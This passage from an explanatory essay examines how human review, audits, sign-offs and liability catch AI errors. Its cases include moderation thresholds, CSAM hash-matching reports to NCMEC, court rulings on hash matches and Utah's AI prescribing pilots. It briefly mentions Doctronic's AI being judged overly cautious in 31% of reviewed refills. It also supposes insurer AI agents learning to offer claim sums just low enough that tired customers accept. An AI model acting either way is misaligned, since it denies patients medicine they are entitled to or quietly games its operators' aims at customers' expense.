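| 80 or more | Nothing | 2,200 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 95 or more | 80 to 94 | 200 | 3,000 | 10 |
| 95 or more | 50 to 94 | 200 | 1,000 | 50 |

Lowering the threshold for automatic removal from 95 to 80 catches 3,000 more harmful posts a day but also removes 2,000 more harmless ones. Ten reviewers would catch the same 3,000 without removing the harmless ones. Another 40 reviewers would catch only 2,000 more, or 50 each, because nine in ten of the posts they read would be harmless.

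A platform with no reviewers still has to decide what to do with posts that score 80 to 94, of which 60% are harmful. As with accepting a report after a partial check, the decision depends on how much damage each mistake does. If wrongly removing a post is as bad as leaving a harmful one up, the platform should remove posts that are more than 50% likely to be harmful, including these. If a wrongful removal is twice as bad, the threshold is 67% and the platform should leave them up. Two people can agree on every number in the first table and still disagree about how bad each mistake is, and a better classifier would only reduce the number of posts they disagree about. They may also disagree about which posts are harmful. Software maintainers argue about whether a bug is a vulnerability too, but the project can usually settle the matter by saying what its program is meant to withstand. A platform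 can write its own rules on hate speech or war footage, but it still has to answer to the people it silences, the people those posts hurt, and governments that want different things.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would require much higher confidence from its systems before they removed a post. Its integrity report for the first quarter of that year recorded about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter, and small rises in bullying and graphic violence. Both changes are roughly what one would expect from the tables. But Meta also relaxed some of its rules that month, so the higher thresholds may not explain the whole drop in mistakes.

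### Matching known images

Hardly anyone disputes that platforms should remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so its moderation is the easiest to automate. Platforms find much of it by computing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file and comparing it with the hashes of known material. In *United States v. Brillhart*, the appeals judge Newsom (2026) describes a kind of hash that changes whenever a photograph is altered. Two files with the same hash of this kind are, for practical purposes, the same file, but cropping a picture can prevent a match.

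Looser methods also catch altered copies. In *United States v. Johnson*, another appeals court decision, Pan (2026) says that Google's video tool can flag exact copies, slightly modified ones, and prohibited clips mixed in with other footage. But as matching gets looser, it will flag more innocent files.

The list itself can be very reliable. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the non-profit American clearing house for reports of abuse, had shared over 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies by the end of 2025. Its analysts review a file at least three times before adding it, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Software can then recognise every copy, so a few careful checks can replace many later ones. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC over 20 years.

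Matches against a reliable list can still be wrong. Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web for possible CSAM before using them to train AI models. In a letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) disclosed that it had sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports from this scanning in 2025. People then reviewed the reports and confirmed 4,376. Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives.

Amazon had deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, a spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). The number of comparisons helps to explain how a scan can go so wrong. Suppose a company compares 2 billion files with 10 million hashes, and only one comparison in 20 billion produces a false match. The scan will still produce

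2,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 / 20,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 false matches.

Amazon's low threshold was sensible for cleaning training data, because removing a million files out of billions hardly affects a model, but it was a bad one for telling a clearing house that somebody had probably found evidence of a crime. Amazon could have removed everything above the threshold and reported only what a person had confirmed. At ten seconds an item, one person could have checked all the matches in about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of work. By August 2026 Amazon had started confirming such matches before reporting them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

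The false reports contained no information about users, so they can't have led police to many innocent people. But they did mislead the public. They made up over two-thirds of the 1.5 million reports that NCMEC linked to generative AI in 2025, and a reader could easily have thought that figure meant a huge number of AI-generated abuse images. A researcher's blog post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society corrected this in January 2026, after Bloomberg reported that Amazon had been matching files against known material. However, the post assumed that every report was a known image of a real victim, and Amazon's own review showed three months later that almost none were.

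On Amazon Photos, where a match points to a particular customer's account, people verify the matches. The service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025, according to Amazon's annual report on the subject.

### From the platform to the police

American law does not require companies to search for CSAM, but once they know of it they must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC then makes the report available to the police. In a case Pan describes, Google's software flagged files in Stephen Johnson's online storage in October 2020 and sent NCMEC 19 reports, which nobody at Google had looked at. NCMEC's computers added what information they could find and forwarded the reports to a regional police task force, again without a person looking at them. The task force passed them to a detective in Washington, who opened the first few files in December. Police arrested Johnson in October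 2021, and a jury convicted him.

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, over 99% of them from companies. About 9% involved users in the United States, 77% involved users abroad, and the rest had no known origin. NCMEC escalated around 53,000 reports, or about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

NCMEC classifies most reports as "referrals", meaning that the company supplied enough information for police to act, usually including details of the user and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if the information is inadequate or the image has already gone viral. In 2025 it counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. Referrals made up about four in five reports, but this share is approximate because the two counts add up to 2 million more than the total number of reports.

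Police judged over 80% of the Snapchat reports on which they gave feedback to be unusable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The share for all Snapchat reports could be lower, because officers may be more likely to send feedback when they are annoyed. The same document describes problems with reports from other platforms. Only 4% of those from the dating app Grindr gave any location, down from 35% the year before, and TikTok and Discord routinely reported material that had nothing to do with children.

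Police can struggle to act on a report when the evidence is a classifier's prediction. Meta uses a classifier to predict which users who claim to be adults are really children, and it reports sexual conversations with them. Police complained that the reports did not explain why Meta thought the user was a child, so officers could not persuade a judge to let them request the account's records. They also lacked the staff to visit every such user based on the report alone. In its reply to the Senate, Meta (2026) wrote that its text-based reports now include at least 30 messages from the conversation, in case the user mentions their age, and that it labels reports when the classifier is the only sign that the user is a child.

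*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, found that officers were overwhelmed by the number of CyberTipline reports and struggled to tell which ones mattered most. Two reports might each describe a person uploading one image, and only an investigation would show that one of those people was also abusing a child.

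The load has changed since then. The REPORT Act, passed in 2024, made companies report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children as well as CSAM. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million. Meta also sent many duplicate reports in mid-2025 after it began scanning more of Instagram.

A coding error at NCMEC caused some of the overload. Meta and NCMEC had agreed that reports of less serious sexual conversations should not go straight to the American task forces that investigate these crimes, but in January 2026 Meta discovered that the error was sending them there anyway. Meta, which had an interest in showing that it wasn't solely at fault, says that correcting the error cut the number of reports without abuse images that reached the task forces by about 45%.

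The companies improved their reports too, after the Senate committee opened an inquiry into eight of them in April 2026. X.AI had already resubmitted its earlier reports with more details about the users. The originals contained so little information that over 90% were unusable. Grindr resubmitted about 7,000 reports with locations and promised another 54,000. In August, NCMEC wrote that all eight companies had significantly improved. Better reports should save officers a good deal of wasted work, but even a complete report about a single image may not show whether the person who uploaded it is a danger to a child.

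### Why it matters whether anybody looked

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before they search someone's private files. It does not restrict private companies. If a company has already searched something, police may repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they do not go beyond it. In the leading case, from 1984, employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package and found white powder. The Supreme Court ruled that a government agent could examine the same package without a warrant.

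This rule is hard to apply to a hash match, because a company employee once looked at a file with the same fingerprint but nobody has looked at the suspect's copy. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four images that Luke Wilson attached to emails. A police officer in San Diego opened them without a warrant and used what they showed to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that the officer had needed a warrant to open the images, and threw out Wilson's conviction. Berzon (2021), writing for the court, reasoned that the officer had learned important new information by looking and had intruded on Wilson's privacy more than Google's software had.

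A California state court had already upheld the same search of the same four images in a separate prosecution of Wilson. Other courts have continued to disagree:

| Courts | Must police get a warrant to open an exact match that nobody at the company viewed? |
|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit (2021), Second Circuit (2024), Fourth Circuit (2026) | Yes |
| Fifth Circuit (2018), Sixth Circuit (2020), Eleventh Circuit (2026), Wisconsin Supreme Court (2026) | No |
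| District of Columbia Circuit (2026) | Undecided |

The Fourth Circuit sided with the Second and Ninth in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* (2026). The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in July. Judge Newsom reasoned that a matching hash had already identified the file, so the officer who opened it learned nothing materially new. The Wisconsin Supreme Court asked whether it was a "virtual certainty" that the officer would find only what the company had described, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026).

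That argument depends on the match being exact. In Johnson's case, Google's tool could also flag altered or partial copies, and Pan knew of no court that had excused police from getting a warrant after an inexact match. The court did not decide that question. It upheld the conviction because the detective was entitled to rely on a magistrate judge's advice. After opening a few files, the detective had applied for a warrant to view them, and the magistrate judge had refused to issue one, saying it was unnecessary. Amazon's results suggest that courts are right to be careful about loose matching, although Google's tool may be far more accurate than Amazon's was.

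Needing a warrant slows a case down but rarely ends it. The Second Circuit wrote that a hash match may well give police sufficient grounds for one. Getting a warrant can take days or weeks, and evidence may disappear in the meantime, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*. The REPORT Act has reduced the risk of losing evidence by making companies preserve reported material for a year instead of 90 days, but it does not protect a child who is in danger while police wait for the warrant.

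If someone at the company looked at each file before reporting it, police could usually open the file without a warrant anywhere in the country. Companies sent NCMEC 61.8 million files in 2025. At ten seconds each, viewing them all would take about 172,000 hours, which is a year's work for 86 people. The largest technology companies could easily afford this. But Congress can't simply order them to, because a company that searches on the government's instructions may count as the government's agent, and its searches might then need warrants too.

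### What the Digital Services Act makes visible

Outsiders seldom see mistakes as clearly as Amazon's. The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to make them more visible. Platforms must tell users why they removed or restricted a post, and whether software detected the post or made the decision. All but the smallest platforms also send these explanations to a public database. They must regularly report how many people complained, how many decisions they reversed, and the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. They may not leave the decision on a complaint to software alone.

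The database shows how much platforms automate, but it is much less useful for judging whether their decisions are right, because it does not contain the posts needed to recheck them. An "error rate" can also be calculated in several ways. About 99.6% of Amazon's alerts were wrong, but if it scanned at least 2 billion items, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.06% of them. A company could honestly publish either number, and most readers would draw opposite conclusions from them.

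Appeals can also give a misleading picture of the error rate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, so the true error rate is 5%. Users appeal a fifth of the wrongful removals and 1% of the rest, and the platform decides every appeal correctly. It receives 19,500 appeals and reverses 10,000 decisions. It can report that it reversed 51% of appealed decisions, or 1% of all removals, and neither figure is close to 5%. If appealing became easier, both figures would change even if the software stayed the same.

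To measure the true rate, the platform would have to recheck random samples of both the posts it removed and the posts it left up. The reviewers should not know what the software decided, or they may simply agree with it.

### Replacing the reviewers

Some platforms are cutting the staff who could check AI's moderation decisions. In August 2025 TikTok told hundreds of moderation staff in Britain that their jobs were at risk, as it moved work to AI and to other offices. Platforms that make this change often cite the share of removals that software now makes. That share would rise as software took over more of the work, even if it made twice as many mistakes as the people it replaced.

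In the example with the million posts, a platform could dismiss its ten reviewers and let software remove everything that scored 80 or more. It would leave up the same 3,000 harmful posts, so a manager who watched only that number would see no difference, but the number of harmless posts removed would rise from 200 a day to 2,200. Amazon is a real but extreme example of what reviewers can catch, since people rejected all but 4 in 1,000 of the matches its software reported. It is not a fair guide to social platforms, whose classifiers may be much more accurate and whose reviewers also make plenty of mistakes.

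Another reason to replace human moderators, which hardly applies to software maintainers or lawyers, is that people who spend their days looking at violence and abuse can become ill from it. The reports that turn out to be true may harm them most. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators that the work had damaged their mental health.

Matching already spares people many of these viewings. Companies sent NCMEC 55.7 million images and videos in 2025, of which only 21.2 million were unique. Once an analyst has labelled a file, NCMEC's systems recognise later copies, so nobody has to view it again to establish what it shows. Staff can then spend more time on new images, which are the most likely to show a child who is still being abused.

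## Dividing the work between AI producers and responsible people

A platform that replaces its moderators with AI still needs someone to notice the AI's mistakes and someone to pay for them. It could have people check every item, check only the riskiest ones, or audit a sample and fix the causes of any mistakes. It could also leave the checking to the AI's producer and make the producer pay for failures.

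### Four arrangements for the same work

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 letters telling people what their insurance covers, and 200 of them (2%) contain a fault. Checking a letter costs $10, and checks catch 80% of faults. Each missed fault costs $1,000. If nobody checks the letters, the faults cost $200,000.

Checking every letter costs $100,000 and misses 40 faults, for a total of $140,000.

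To check by risk, the company needs a way to rank the letters. Suppose software picks out 2,000 unusual letters that contain 140 of the faults. Checking those costs $20,000 and catches 112 faults, leaving 88 across all 10,000 letters. Including the harm from those 88, the total cost is $108,000. Checking the other 8,000 letters would waste money, because each $10 check would prevent only $6 of harm on average.

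An audit of 500 randomly chosen letters costs $5,000 and finds about eight faults, which hardly helps the people who receive this batch. But suppose the auditors trace the eight faults to an outdated price list that causes half of all the faults. If the producer replaces the list, the next batch has only 100 faults.

Under a guarantee, the producer pays $1,000 for every faulty letter and decides how much to check. Checking letters according to their risk costs it the least, so it has to charge at least $108,000 for the guarantee.

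| Arrangement | Letters checked | Faults missed | Total cost | Who answers for a missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 10,000 | 40 | $140,000 | Usually the person who approved the letter |
| Check by risk | 2,000 | 88 | $108,000 | Whoever decided which letters to skip |
| Audit a sample, this batch | 500 | 192 | $197,000 | Whoever runs the process |
| Audit a sample, next batch | 500 | 96 | $101,000 | Whoever runs the process |
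| Producer's guarantee | 2,000, by the producer's choice | 88 | $108,000 plus profit | The producer |

The ranking depends on how much harm a fault does. If each fault does more than about $1,700 of harm, checking everything is cheaper than checking by risk. At $10,000 a fault, checking everything costs $500,000 and checking by risk costs $900,000. A company can also combine methods. If it audited a sample, replaced the price list and then kept checking by risk, the next batch would cost less than $70,000.

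The guarantee works only if customers notice the faults and can make the producer pay. If only a tenth of faults led to a payment, checking even the riskiest letters would save the producer less than it cost. The producer would stop checking and pay out $20,000, and customers would bear the other $180,000. In this example, the producer keeps checking only if at least 18% of faults lead to a payment. More generally, in Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm's effort to verify its output falls to zero as the share of the harm it has to pay for falls to zero.

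### Do people catch the errors?

The example assumes that a checker catches 80% of faults. If the checker caught only 50%, checking every letter would cost $100,000 and still let through $100,000 of harm, which is no better than not checking.

Experiments give reasons to doubt the 80%. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 80% and 20% correctly. With so many wrong suggestions, the radiologists had many chances to become suspicious. People may defer even more to a product that is nearly always right.

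Rare faults are also harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People also miss more as they tire. In Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour.

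These experiments are old, or use tasks much simpler than reviewing a legal brief or a program. But they test people, who have changed far less than AI has. They also suggest that if better models make faults rarer, each checker will probably catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Giving checkers the AI's explanation may not help, because explanations have often failed to reduce people's deference to machines, according to Naito's review of earlier research. A model can produce equally fluent explanations for wrong and right answers. Patent examiners granted weaker patents when they had fewer hours for each application, so giving checkers more time should help.

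A manager may not notice that checking has become worse. If the checkers' catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, they would report 100 faulty letters instead of 160, and the manager might conclude that the AI had improved. Naito points out that institutions respond only to the errors they detect, while undetected errors increase.

The company can avoid this by slipping, say, 100 letters with known faults in among the 10,000. For an extra $1,000, it could see directly how many of those faults the checkers caught. The planted letters would also make faults less rare, which might keep the checkers more alert. The company could also have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. That takes longer, so it might do this only for a sample.

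### The prescribing pilot in Utah

In October 2026, Utah let the company Nolla Health use AI to diagnose acne and prescribe creams for it. The pilot moves from checking everything to auditing a sample, and the company is responsible for harm throughout.

*Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) describes a system in which patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. For the first 100 patients, two physicians separately review every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI refers to a person. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious harm to any patient,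 and written approval from the state.

The next table gives the chance that reviewers see at least one example of an error, assuming they recognise it. The last two columns also assume that 2,000 patients a month eventually use the service, so physicians review 200 of them.

| How often the error occurs | In the first 100 patients | In the first 500 | In one month's sample of 200 | In a year of samples |
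|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 87% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 18% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 21% |

The early stages can therefore detect an AI that often prescribes the wrong cream, but they can't show that serious errors are rare. If none of the first 500 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about six patients in a thousand. Sampling eventually finds errors that affect one patient in a thousand, but by the end of the year about 22 patients outside the samples would have had the same error.

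Utah has limited the harm such errors can do. According to the Utah AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and similar skin treatments, and it must turn away or refer children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. A severe reaction must be reported within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. The office says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer could do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. The same three stages would be much too weak for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand.

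A physician reviews every reported side effect, which gives the company a second way to find errors. But a patient whose skin gets worse may delete the app without reporting it. The physician also can't tell from the file that a patient gave a false answer in the questionnaire.

The 95% target can stop a mediocre system. If physicians would agree with the AI only 90% of the time, it has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in its first 100 cases. But this holds only if seeing the AI's choice doesn't influence the physicians. If the AI is wrong in ten of 100 cases and the physicians go along with five of those errors, they will agree with it 95 times and it will meet the target.

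An earlier Utah pilot shows that the method of counting agreement matters too. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Its physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When they didn't approve a renewal, a second physician reviewed it, and counting either physician's approval raised the figure to 97%. The system would therefore meet a 95% target like Nolla's only if the second physician's approvals counted. The 97% is also somewhat generous, because the second physician reviewed only renewals that the first hadn't approved, and might have objected to some that the first did approve.

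Doctronic's AI declined to renew 28% of the prescriptions, and physicians considered it overly cautious in 31% of the cases they reviewed. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more, which would help patients who need their medicine. Physicians would then have to measure agreement again, because the 91% agreement rate describes the system before the adjustment.

Utah has already tightened one of Doctronic's conditions. The company could originally leave the first phase after a total of 250 refills across a list of 191 drugs. That is little more than one refill per drug, and a few common drugs could have accounted for nearly all the refills. Utah now requires 250 refills for each group of drugs.

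In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic pilot to stop immediately, saying it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every refill. That was a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't apply to the later phases, when the AI sends refills directly to pharmacists.

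After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence yet of how much patients benefited.

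A company would want to leave the first stage because physician review is expensive relative to what patients pay. Nolla charges from $4.99 a month. If a physician earned $150 an hour and spent five minutes on a case, one review would cost $12.50, or about two and a half months of fees at that price. Reviewing only 10% of cases would reduce the average cost to $1.25 per patient.

### Setting the aim and underwriting the result

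Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to adopt a structure they call the "AI sandwich". People at the top decide what they want and turn it into instructions and limits. AI agents do the work. People at the bottom, whom the paper calls liability underwriters, look for hidden faults and accept responsibility for the result. Firms would no longer need most of the managers who now coordinate other people's work.

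Nolla's pilot in Utah divides the work in roughly this way. The company and the state decide which patients and medicines the AI may deal with, the AI prescribes, and physicians check its prescriptions. However, Catalini and colleagues want the same people or firm to verify the work and bear the loss, whereas in the pilot physicians verify the work and the company or its insurer bears most of the loss. If the company also decides how long physicians get for each case, it has some reason to allow enough time, because it will pay for the mistakes.

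With this structure, people don't need to understand how the AI works, only to be able to verify what it produced. The weak point is the instructions. For example, an insurer might tell its AI agents to close claims quickly, and the agents might learn to offer sums just high enough that tired customers accept. Every letter may be accurate and every payment within the rules, so an underwriter who checks letters against the instructions will approve them all. The people who set the aim therefore need to hear from customers as well as from checkers.

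Catalini and colleagues also predict that the best checkers will gather in a few large firms, because accepting responsibility takes money. A firm that guarantees a million decisions needs enough money to cover the losses of a bad year, and good records of past failures to know what it can safely guarantee. A new competitor would have neither. Customers of the large firms might get reliable work but pay a high price for it, while everybody else makes do with unchecked output.

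### Where future checkers will come from

A junior lawyer who drafts contracts learns which clauses cause trouble. If AI drafts them instead, the firm saves money now but may have nobody in 15 years who can tell a good contract from a bad one. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simpler version of their model, a person's experience settles at

experience = hours of practice a year / share of experience lost each year.

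Someone who practises for 1,000 hours a year and loses 10% of their experience each year levels off at the equivalent of 10,000 hours. If AI takes over 80% of the practice, that level falls to 2,000, and by the cost formula described earlier, each check costs five times as much at the same pay. But the decline is slow. An expert who starts with 10,000 hours still has about 4,900 after ten years, so a firm could cut its junior staff for a long time before it noticed any difference.

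Training on simulated cases could replace the lost practice. In this example it would take 800 hours a year, or 1,600 if simulation taught half as much per hour as real work. Somebody would have to pay for those hours, whereas junior employees used to practise on work the firm could sell. Catalini and colleagues add that simulation can bring people up to the limit of current knowledge but not beyond it, because AI could already do any task that someone can simulate perfectly.

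There is fairly good evidence that firms are hiring fewer juniors. Wu (2026), in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, gives a 16% relative fall in early-career hiring in occupations exposed to AI. Catalini and colleagues cite earlier work by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Neither figure is evidence that anyone has become worse at checking. These young people would not be senior for another decade or more, and some may be learning faster with AI than they would have in a junior job.

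Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did measure skill, in 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help them find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may explain part of the fall. It also looked at experts who had lost practice rather than juniors who never got any. But the fall happened within months, much faster than the 10% a year in the example.

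However, AI has encouraged some people to start contributing code to curl, and some of them may become maintainers who can judge a flaw report. That will depend on whether they read the code closely or let a model read it for them.

Wu proposes "supervised verification apprenticeships", in which juniors learn by checking AI's work beside an expert. This seems sensible, but it slows the expert down at first, and overloaded teams have the least time to spare.

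### Experts who train their replacements

Catalini and colleagues also warn about what happens to the remaining experts. When a physician corrects an AI's prescription, the company can use the correction to train the next version. They call this the "codifier's curse", because experts are paid for knowledge that will later make them less necessary.

Experts might do better if they all refused to correct an AI's work, but none of them gains much by refusing alone. Suppose 1,000 specialists can each earn $10,000 by correcting the AI's work, and each set of corrections eventually lowers every specialist's income by $50. A specialist who accepts earns $10,000 and loses only $50 from their own corrections, but if all 1,000 accept, each loses $50,000.

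Catalini and colleagues argue for this but don't measure it. The Utah pilots fit the first half of their argument. Doctronic plans to use its physicians' reviews to adjust the AI, and each successful stage of Nolla's pilot reduces the share of cases that a physician has to read. Nobody has shown that physicians earn less as a result, and a state with too few doctors may have plenty of other work for them.

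The warning also matters less where experts are overloaded or unpaid. If a curl maintainer publishes the reasons for rejecting a report, AI models may stop sending similar ones, which would give the maintainer more free time without reducing their income.

### When a signature only assigns blame

An organisation can require a person to approve everything an AI produces without giving that person a real chance to check it. Suppose a hospital asks a doctor to sign 200 AI-written reports in an eight-hour day. Reading one properly takes ten minutes, so the doctor can read only 48. If 2% of the reports are wrong, about three of the four wrong reports will be among the 152 that the doctor signed without reading properly. Patients are then hardly any safer, even though a doctor approved every report.

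Naito reports that the researcher Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Blaming somebody who lacked the time, information or authority to refuse is unfair. It is also useless, because a doctor threatened with punishment still can't do 33 hours of reading in eight. The doctor could refuse to sign, but an employer who wants 200 signatures a day can find another doctor. A fair rule would let the doctor stop after 48 signatures without penalty and hold the hospital responsible for the rest.

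The lawyer's duty to check a brief before signing it is much easier to defend, because looking up a case is quick and the lawyer decides when the brief is ready to file. Requiring a signature can improve quality there because the lawyer is able to do the checking that the signature certifies.

An organisation can test whether its sign-offs work by planting errors and counting how many the signers catch. It can also check how long each approval takes and how often signers refuse. A 15-second approval of a 20-page report shows that the signer hasn't read it, but a lack of refusals is less conclusive because the work may be excellent.

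Laws that require human oversight often assume that the overseers can keep up with the work. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have overseers who can detect and correct problems. Naito argues that such oversight becomes nominal once overseers have more work than they have time to do.

Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries the name and licence of a physician. In the last stage of Nolla's pilot, up to nine in ten prescriptions will not be reviewed by anyone, before or after they go out. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as the right answer. A physician's name on an unread prescription provides some accountability but no judgement about that patient. It would be reasonable to hold the physician responsible for approving the rules that the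 AI follows and for acting on the results of the sample reviews, but not for missing an error in a file that the pilot was not designed to show them.

### Liability and insurance

Utah partly addresses this by making the company answerable too. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its system. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes, and injured patients can still sue. Companies in the prescribing pilots must also have malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or be able to pay claims themselves.

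Most businesses have no such contract with a state, but using AI doesn't generally excuse them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because a chatbot on its website had misdescribed its refund rules. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people.

A European Union directive goes further for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a bad investment made on an AI's advice. It also exempts open-source software supplied outside any business, which protects a volunteer who maintains a free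 library. A company that builds the library into a product it sells may still have to pay for the library's faults.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses, written by the data company Verisk, to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. A business that relies on its ordinary policy may have no cover for a chatbot's mistakes.

Such cover is hard to price when there is little past experience. If 500 patients use a service and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.6%. If the average claim cost $50,000, the fair price of insuring one patient would be anywhere from $0 to $300.

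AI failures may also happen all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 doctors, each with a 1% chance of making a costly mistake in a given year. It can expect about ten claims a year and rarely many more than 20. If all 1,000 doctors rely on the same AI model, and that model has a 1% chance of a serious flaw each year, the insurer can expect 1,000 claims in one year out of 100 and none in the other 99. The average is still ten claims a year, but only a very large insurer could survive the year with 1,000.

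Catalini and colleagues nevertheless expect companies to compete by selling guaranteed results, because once everybody has capable AI, willingness to pay for failures will be one of the few things that set a seller apart. They want governments to encourage this through strict liability and compulsory insurance. Having to pay for failures should make producers check more, as the guarantee in the first example did. It will do less where victims can't tell that AI caused their loss or where the producer has too little money to pay, and no payment can undo the most serious injuries.

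### The case for leaving the checking to machines

Many people would expect all this human checking to be temporary. Suppose a company in the first example buys an AI checker that costs five cents a letter. It catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the good letters, so people have to look at 670 letters and, let us assume, judge them all correctly. The total is

$500 for the software + $6,700 for people + $20,000 for the 20 missed faults = $27,200.

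That is about a quarter of the cost of having people check by risk. The AI checker would still be cheaper if it caught only about half of the faults. After the AI check, having people read the remaining letters would be worthwhile only if a missed fault cost more than about $6,000.

Programmers at the software firm that handed much of its code review to AI did not have to undo a larger share of changes, though hidden defects may still appear.

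Human review can also make decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding the people tended to reduce performance. The experiments used older models, and newer ones beat people at more tasks, so the problem may have become more common.

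Naito replies, correctly, that somebody has to verify the AI checker too. But testing one checker on a few hundred letters takes far less work than verifying every letter it reads. The test may overstate how well the checker works, because planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones, and a checker can miss the same kinds of fault as the model that wrote the letters. The company could also read 500 of the letters that passed, but it would expect to find only one fault, which is too few to tell whether the checker had missed 20 faults in the whole batch or 60.

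Naito also rejects the idea that weak oversight is acceptable once AI makes fewer mistakes than people. Naito argues that where mistakes are very harmful, the total number of failures matters, and it can rise even as the error rate falls. An error rate of 2% over 10,000 decisions produces 200 failures, while 0.5% over 100,000 produces 500. This is a good reason to worry about 100,000 lawsuits or patents, which impose costs on other people, but a poor reason to withhold treatment from patients who would otherwise see no doctor, since each faces a quarter of the risk and may gain a great deal.
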